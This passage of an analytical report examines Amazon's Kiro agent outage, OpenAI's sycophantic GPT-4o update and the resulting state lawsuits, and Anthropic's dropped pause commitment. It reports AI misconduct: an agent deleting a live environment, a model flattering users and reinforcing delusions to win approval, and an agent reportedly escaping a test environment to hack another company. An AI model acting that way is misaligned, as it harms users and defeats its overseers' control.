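This is one reason the argument over a second incident matters. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that an earlier outage had involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant. Amazon's replies changed in emphasis over time:

- It told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and that both incidents were user error.
- It wrote in the blog post that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false".
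- A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

These statements can all be true, but someone who read only the blog post could easily conclude that there had been no second incident. The newspaper repeated in March that AWS had suffered at least two. If Amazon is right about where the second incident happened, a fair comparison would also have to include changes that agents made in the rest of the company. There is still no public account of what the second incident disrupted or for how long.

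### A second pair of eyes

According to the employees, AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers in both cases did not need that approval. After December, Amazon introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems).

The new rule is sensible whichever explanation is right, since a colleague could catch an engineer's mistake or an agent's bad plan. Its effect depends on what the colleague reviews. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves each change would see a deletion before it happens, but if the colleague only approves an engineer's request for access, the engineer could still start an agent whose commands nobody else sees.

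AWS warns in *Four security principles* that people who must approve every action start to do so by reflex, which shifts liability to humans "placed in a position to fail". It advises companies to save human decisions for actions with serious consequences, which would surely include deleting a live environment. In a survey of 1,100 developers that TechTarget cites, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells software for checking code.

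### Amazon's reasons to promote Kiro

Amazon had a commercial interest in what people concluded about the outage because it sells Kiro by subscription. In the same month as the outage, Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025) advertised a Kiro agent that could work "for hours or days without constant intervention". The employees' account does not identify which version of Kiro the engineers used, so it may not have been this one. Even so, the conclusion that the outage was "not an AI autonomy issue" was convenient for Amazon, which had just begun selling autonomous agents.

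Amazon was also urging its own staff to use the tool. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that it tracked this closely. A few weeks before the outage, Amazon told engineers in a memo that it did not plan to support any more coding tools from other companies (Reuters, *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, 2025).

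None of this shows that the engineer in December felt pressure to let Kiro work alone, since a developer can meet a weekly target by asking for help with a single function. The stronger criticism is that Amazon was measuring adoption before it made a second review mandatory.

Later reports suggest that the pressure affected behaviour. In May 2026 Amazon closed KiroRank, an internal ranking of AI use, after staff had given agents pointless tasks to raise their rank, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had told staff that their usage would not count in performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported that several employees worried that managers were watching it anyway. After many requests, Amazon has since let employees use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude,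 according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

### The same defence in March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had several outages in early March, including one of nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a run of incidents, and described safeguards for new uses of AI as not yet fully established. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion proves little by itself, since people also cut errors from drafts.

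Amazon wrote in its reply that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that one was "unrelated to AI". Later in the same reply, it said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The outdated wiki and the engineer's trust in the advice were part of the cause, but so was the AI tool that gave it. Readers can see the problem with "user error" in Amazon's own account, without relying on anonymous sources.

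Other parts of the reply are harder to fault. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its early claims. The two companies still disagree about whether Amazon began requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Financial Times reported that it had, based on the briefing note, but Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements.

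### What AWS now tells customers

In March, AWS described new settings that let a customer allow an agent to read stored files but not delete them, even if the developer using the agent can do both. AWS provides the exact rules to copy. The settings apply only when the agent's request passes through a connecting service that AWS runs. AWS acknowledged in April that an agent bypasses them when it runs ordinary commands.

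By August, AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* was advising customers to give agents their own limited credentials for outside tools, "rather than the developer's own", and to require human approval for irreversible actions. Employees had described nearly the opposite arrangement, in which Kiro had its operator's permissions. The advice is for customers, so it doesn't show how AWS's engineers now run Kiro.

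Amazon has also given agents more to do. In August it launched Kiro Crew, which SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026) describes as a system for coding around the clock. In November, an Amazon engineer credited thousands of autonomous agents with writing every line of AWS Emulator, a new product that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer (Goldberg, 2026, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*). Writing a new product is safer than changing a live one, because people can test the code before anyone depends on it. But Amazon treated the agents' work as the reason the product exists, nine months after calling an agent's part in an outage a coincidence.

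## OpenAI: what it said about ChatGPT's safety, and the states' lawsuits

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI explained in some detail how it had released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people too much. It was more open than Amazon, which never published the records that could have settled the argument over Kiro. Florida has since quoted one of OpenAI's explanations in a lawsuit that accuses the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. At least 11 other states have also sued.

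### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI called the fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* uses the word for models that pursue human approval above all else, for example by giving answers that look better to the person rating them but aren't better.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, including for people's mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation OpenAI published on 29 April.

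By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

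A modest change in the weights can have this effect. As a made-up example, suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.4 on user feedback, because people dislike hearing that their plan is bad. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The combined scores are:

| Share of the score that comes from user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
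|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total score once user feedback makes up more than about 29% of that score, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update:

| Check | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Any test for sycophancy |
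| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt the model was "slightly off" | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No problem that OpenAI reported | Mostly about malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health |
| A trial with a small group of users | The users seemed to like it | Whether they liked it because it flattered them |

Users' approval had helped push the model towards flattery during training, and OpenAI then tested the model partly through a user trial that also measured approval. A more flattering model would tend to do well in such a trial. The expert testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on whether ordinary users were pleased.

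OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, even though a few expert testers were uneasy about it. Its May post called this "the wrong call", but the decision was more reasonable than that suggests. The testers were mainly concerned about a change in tone and style, and a company that held back every update somebody found odd would release very little.

The lack of a pre-release test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made any of this work part of its pre-release checks.

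### How good the explanations were

In the April post, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but it did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, an entry on his software blog, recalled calling the April post "relatively thin" and compared the May post to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary, pointed out that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some users' delusions and that the update made the problem worse.

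The May post comes close to a grounded claim. OpenAI named the checks, described the result of each in general terms and admitted that the testers who had doubts were right. But it gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many testers had doubts, how many users took part in the trial, or how much more sycophantic the new version was.

The statement was also more believable than an ordinary assurance because it was embarrassing and opponents could use it against the company. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as evidence of fault, so that companies aren't discouraged from fixing problems. That protection usually doesn't cover a company's own account of what went wrong.

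OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good.
- It would test for sycophancy before releasing a model.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

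Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes its models' limitations, but they rarely learn when it blocks a launch. OpenAI kept at least one promise, since its GPT-5 system card that August included tests for sycophancy.

### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, in an 83-page complaint with ten claims. *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October. Nagle (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*, describes those suits as coordinated.

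Texas also sued later in October, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Texas sued under the same consumer law it had used against Pieces Technologies over a hallucination rate. California sued on 16 November and Oregon the next day. Oregon wants at least $2 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

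The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, and encouraged or assisted suicide and violence. They are particularly concerned about children. Many of the individual cases they describe come from private lawsuits by families, which courts have not yet decided.

The states also describe a commercial motive. In a passage in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, Idaho argues that misleading people about safety made them trust ChatGPT more, which brought OpenAI more users, personal data and revenue.

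### A dangerous product and a misleading claim

US law treats whether a product is dangerous and whether its maker misled people about it as separate questions. A chainsaw is dangerous, but a company that sells one with accurate warnings isn't misleading anyone. Workado's AI detector was harmless by comparison, but its advertising was misleading.

Florida's complaint raises both questions. Four of its claims show the difference:

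| Claim | What Florida sets out to show | Does it depend on what OpenAI said or left out? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | Yes |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI said something false and important, knew or should have known it was false, and consumers relied on it and came to harm | Yes |
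| Unfair practice | OpenAI's conduct caused substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh | Not necessarily |
| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Not directly |

According to the lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

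Deception is the easiest of these claims to separate from the tragedies. To win on it, Florida would have to prove that what OpenAI said or left out was likely to mislead a reasonable person and leave them worse off. It would not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

The claim also avoids some of OpenAI's defences in private lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has argued in those cases that ChatGPT isn't a product, so it can't be a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. That argument could defeat a claim about defective design, but Florida's deception law covers the advertising of "any good or service". OpenAI has also relied on free speech, judging by a widow's objection in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Even if the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's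 answers, it doesn't protect misleading advertising.

Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each violation if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations in a case against Meta and imposed a penalty of $375 million. New Mexico's limit was $5,000 per violation, so the same count in Florida could lead to a penalty of up to $750 million.

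### Safety as "core to our mission"

OpenAI's website describes safety as "core to our mission", which Florida calls a false assurance.

To show that OpenAI knew better, Florida alleges in its complaint that Altman pledged 20% of the company's computing power to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. The state says the team got between 1% and 2%, mostly on the oldest machines, before OpenAI dissolved it. It also alleges that, because Google was about to release a rival model, Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

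The same complaint quotes Altman defending OpenAI's general approach at the TED conference in 2025. He said that companies learn to build safe systems through an "iterative process of deploying them to the world" while the stakes are relatively low. The sycophancy episode supports both sides. Real use revealed within days a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, but hundreds of millions of people were using the product in the meantime, some of them in distress.

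OpenAI gave a stronger answer in September 2026, when it told reporters that it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Unlike a mission statement, a pause sets a developer back. But this one shows only what OpenAI was doing that month, not whether it put safety first in 2024.

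### "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default"

Florida's fraud claim rests mainly on the sentence "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". OpenAI also told parents in a LinkedIn advertisement that ChatGPT had built-in "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age checks, so OpenAI could not know which users were teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family links accounts. Florida also cites outside studies in which researchers posing as teenagers got harmful advice from ChatGPT. If these allegations are right, the advertisement could be literally true and still mislead, because "always-on" protections do little for a 14-year-old whom the system treats as an adult.

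OpenAI responds that it has built protections for young people and is improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to parental controls, break reminders and safeguards suited to users' ages, and said that "no system is perfect", according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on suicide and sexual topics. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that many of the allegations may concern events before then. The states reply that extra safeguards don't prove that ChatGPT is now safe enough.

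Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's teen version with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. For a quarter of the prompts, the chatbot offered no hotline, named professional or other source of help, according to Freedom Bunker's account of the Oregon suit. A system that offers help three times out of four does literally "help" keep teenagers safe, but a court would have to decide whether a parent would read OpenAI's sentence that way. The test was done in October 2026, so it can't show what OpenAI knew when it advertised to parents earlier that year.

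Arizona also objects to ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's App Store. The state says the rating means parents should expect only "infrequent" profanity, sexual content, violence and references to drugs, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Someone could check this by counting how often such content appears, if Apple or OpenAI defined "infrequent."

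### "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket"

Altman promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida argues that OpenAI made such claims while knowing that ChatGPT often gives false information, and that its advertisements did not mention this.

As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites bad tax advice, court fines against lawyers who submitted cases ChatGPT had invented, and an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. The 45% covers several companies' assistants and only news questions, so it is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT is wrong in general.

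Florida can more easily prove that OpenAI knew ChatGPT makes mistakes, because OpenAI says so in its terms of use. The argument will be about whether that warning is enough. OpenAI can point out that it tells users not to rely on the output as their only source. Florida can answer that advertisers generally can't correct a misleading headline in the small print. According to Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), the state has told the court that a footnote saying the AI can make mistakes would not be enough. OpenAI's reported replies have focused on safeguards and not defended the phrase.

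OpenAI made the most specific of the four statements in July 2025, when it launched an agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. It wrote that on "realistic data science tasks" the agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin". Florida quotes this too, but has done less to disprove it than the other three. The state offers no test of the agent on data science, and its examples of errors are about law, tax, medicine and the news.

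### When a company's words count as a fact

US courts treat a statement as factual if someone could prove it true or false and a reasonable buyer would take it as information. Vague or obviously boastful statements count as puffery. For example, a café's claim to have the best coffee in town is puffery, but its claim to use only organic beans is factual.

The difference is clearer if one asks what evidence would prove each statement wrong:

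| Statement | Evidence that could prove it false |
|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Very hard to name any |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Internal records showing that safety hardly ever affected a decision |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Tests showing that the default protections make little or no difference |
| A safety team will get 20% of the company's computing power | Records of which teams used the computers |
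| The agent surpasses people at data science tasks | Repeating the test and getting a different result |

OpenAI uses versions of the sentence in the top row. When a group of states began investigating the company in June 2026, a spokesperson said, "We take the concerns raised by state attorneys general seriously", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

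Nobody can measure seriousness, and a disaster doesn't prove a lack of it, because careful organisations also make mistakes. To prove a company wasn't serious, a plaintiff would need something like an internal message in which executives admitted they didn't care, and few executives write such messages.

Courts have often sided with companies on this kind of language, as they did with the car seat's "higher standard of safety". In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued the health insurer Cigna, which regulators had penalised for serious failures, over its statements about integrity and compliance with the law. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because it considered the statements too generic to rely on. Consumer law is usually more protective than investor law, since parents choosing an app are not financial analysts, but OpenAI will probably make a similar argument.

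The states' best reply is that context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), another appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became a factual claim when Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Florida could likewise argue that parents read "core to our mission" together with promises of always-on protections. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought. Florida says people chose ChatGPT partly because they thought it was safe, but its complaint contains no survey or other evidence of this.

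OpenAI's response to California's lawsuit combines a general assurance with a claim that readers can check. California sued after one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The state calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Pusateri's reply that "we take misalignment seriously", meaning AI that acts against its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports about the problem. This second statement is more informative because anyone can look up the reports and judge them.

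If courts punish only specific statements, OpenAI's lawyers will have a good reason to delete them. The company could drop "always-on teen safety protections" and keep "core to our mission", and parents would know less. Florida's claims about omissions could prevent this, because a company can also be liable for staying silent about a danger it knows of.

### Alleged, admitted and undecided

Florida says at the start of its complaint that it has personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff thinks are true but hasn't yet established. These include its allegations about what OpenAI knew internally, which come largely from journalism and former employees.

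| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did the April 2025 update make ChatGPT too flattering? | OpenAI admits it |
| Did some testers have doubts before the release? | OpenAI admits it |
| Did OpenAI cut the safety tests for GPT-4o to one week? | Alleged; the complaint quotes OpenAI's own testing team as later calling the process "squeezed" |
| Did the safety team get only 1% to 2% of computing power? | Alleged, mainly from magazine interviews |
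| Did ChatGPT cause the deaths and violence? | Disputed; OpenAI denies responsibility for the Florida State University shooting |
| Did OpenAI's statements mislead reasonable consumers? | No court has decided |

Florida also reads too much into one of OpenAI's admissions. It quotes the phrase "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a description of GPT-4o in general, then links that model to several deaths and other harms. OpenAI was describing an update that was in use for less than a week, and at least one of those deaths happened before it came out. OpenAI's May post, which Florida doesn't cite, would have supported the state's case better. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had known for some time that GPT-4o might be sycophantic and had no test for this before release.

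In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. After that letter, it is harder for OpenAI to say that it didn't know of the wider concern. The letter also went to Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI, which gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that the states are singling it out over problems the whole industry has.

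### Where the cases stand

The Florida case has so far mostly concerned which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July 2026, arguing that one claim depended on a federal children's privacy law. Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned it to state court in September. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him personally.

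On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's "safety, reliability, and accuracy" while the case continues, according to WLRN. The state also wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval. Only the ban on misrepresentation follows directly from the deception claim, and the court could grant it without deciding how dangerous ChatGPT is. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

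The eight states' suits are at an early stage, and their allegations are unproven. Besides honest advertising, the states' requests include limits on AI that can improve itself and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked a federal court on 25 November to dismiss the families' amended claims in the private suits over the Florida State University shooting.

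If a state's case gets past the motions to dismiss, its lawyers can demand OpenAI's test results, release decisions and internal messages. They could then compare what OpenAI told parents about teen protections with what its tests had found when it made those statements.

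## Anthropic: dropping the commitment to pause

OpenAI's safety statements mostly described its values or products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further in September 2023 and promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. In November, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technologists called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

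### How a conditional promise works

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it released the third version, Anthropic (2026) described the idea behind the original as "if-then commitments". A complete commitment of this kind has four parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
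| Test | The developer measures how much a model helps people to make biological weapons |
| Threshold | The model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education |
| Required safeguard | Filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and protection against theft of the model |
| Halt | If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer does not train or release the model |

Without the halt, a developer can release a model while still working on its safeguards. The other three parts matter too, because a developer can avoid the halt without breaking its word if the test is inconclusive or the threshold is vague.

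Anthropic's promise to pause was incomplete from the start. The company grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and defined the second and third in detail, but left the fourth and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover. For those levels, Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked safeguards it had not yet specified.

### What Anthropic removed and what it added

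In its original policy, which the Indian news site Firstpost quotes, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the promise in the same way. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in some situations, but these now depend on its competitors:

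| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
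| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's own list doesn't include the situation in the last row, but it follows from the others, and it is the one Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a listed situation applies.

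For now, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In November METR, a non-profit that Anthropic had let examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR compared the pace with 2025 rather than 2018 to 2024 and looked at only some kinds of task.

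When Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, it promised to disclose more. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must describe how it compares with them and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress, but says these are "not hard commitments".

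An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewer and decides whether its redactions are significant enough to require a review.

Outsiders could learn more about Anthropic's models from these reports than they did from the old policy, but even a damning review would not require the company to stop.

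### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude now passes most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

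Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the highest standards alone. For example, it cited a report by the research institute RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by this stage, but they had moved slowly. It could have made the still-undefined safety levels easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated their purpose.

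Anthropic's main argument was that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

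The argument that a careful developer's pause would make things worse holds only under certain conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless one has a 3% chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4%. If the careful one pauses and the other's risk stays the same, the chance falls to 3%. The pause makes things worse only if it raises the careless developer's risk by more than about one percentage point.

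A lone pause could backfire if a careless developer wins the pausing company's customers and uses the money to move faster, or if it misses out on safety methods the pausing company would have invented. But a pause could lower the risk by easing the race or convincing governments that the danger is real. Anthropic explained how a lone pause could backfire but did not estimate how likely that was. It also acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen".

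Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less flattering reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since finding a dangerous ability could force the company into a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise to stop can distort the tests it depends on.

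### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, already had safety policies that let them respond to less careful rivals. OpenAI added a clause allowing this to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind had used broader wording in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | When it may do less | Conditions |
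|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | No comparable list; it says only that its adoption of the measures may depend on others |
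| Anthropic, February 2026 | At any time, for the measures that it only recommends to the industry | It must publish its reasoning, and needs its board's approval if comparison with rivals is important to its case |

OpenAI's clause is the most specific, and an outsider could check whether the company had announced a change. Its requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds, because almost any safeguard is better than none. If several companies had such a clause, one careless release could let all of them relax their safeguards, as long as each stayed slightly more protective than the worst company.

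Anthropic had the firmest commitment of the three, but its commitment is now looser than OpenAI's, at least for the most dangerous future models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. The index ranked Anthropic first but gave it only a C+.

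### What a promise is worth if its author can rewrite it

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions issued by July 2026, five of them that year. Under the February version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can weaken a promise without advance notice.

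The original promise still had some effect. Anthropic says it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply, and it activated the third safety level in May 2025. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. These are Anthropic's own claims, but the filters exist, and a company that expects to be held to a promise has a reason to prepare to keep it.

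However, Anthropic met the third level at what it called "reasonable costs". A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it reached the levels where it expected stopping to be expensive. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

Laws have not solved this problem. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic responded with a separate and much less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could rewrite it without breaking the law.

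Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly withdrawing a promise has more integrity than keeping it on paper and then silently breaking it or changing it just before a release.

Other companies' conduct gives some support to this view. Gallagher describes three cases:

- xAI wrote in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
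- OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model acting on its own goals, but OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said that those safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods.
- Google updated its Deep Think mode the same month, more than doubling the score of Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning benchmark. It said that its tests of the older model still applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

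But these cases also show the value of leaving a promise in place. Anyone could compare xAI's score with its limit and see that the company had broken its own rule. Withdrawing a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, is more honest than breaking it secretly, but it removes the standard outsiders could have used to judge the company.

It also leaves people who relied on the promise with no remedy, such as an employee who turned down another job because of it. A waiting period would help. If a company could weaken its policy only after six months' notice, it could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't drop a safeguard as soon as it delayed a product. Giving notice still isn't as good as keeping the promise, and because Anthropic dropped this one, buyers and regulators should give less weight to its next.

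### "Not a safe AI company"

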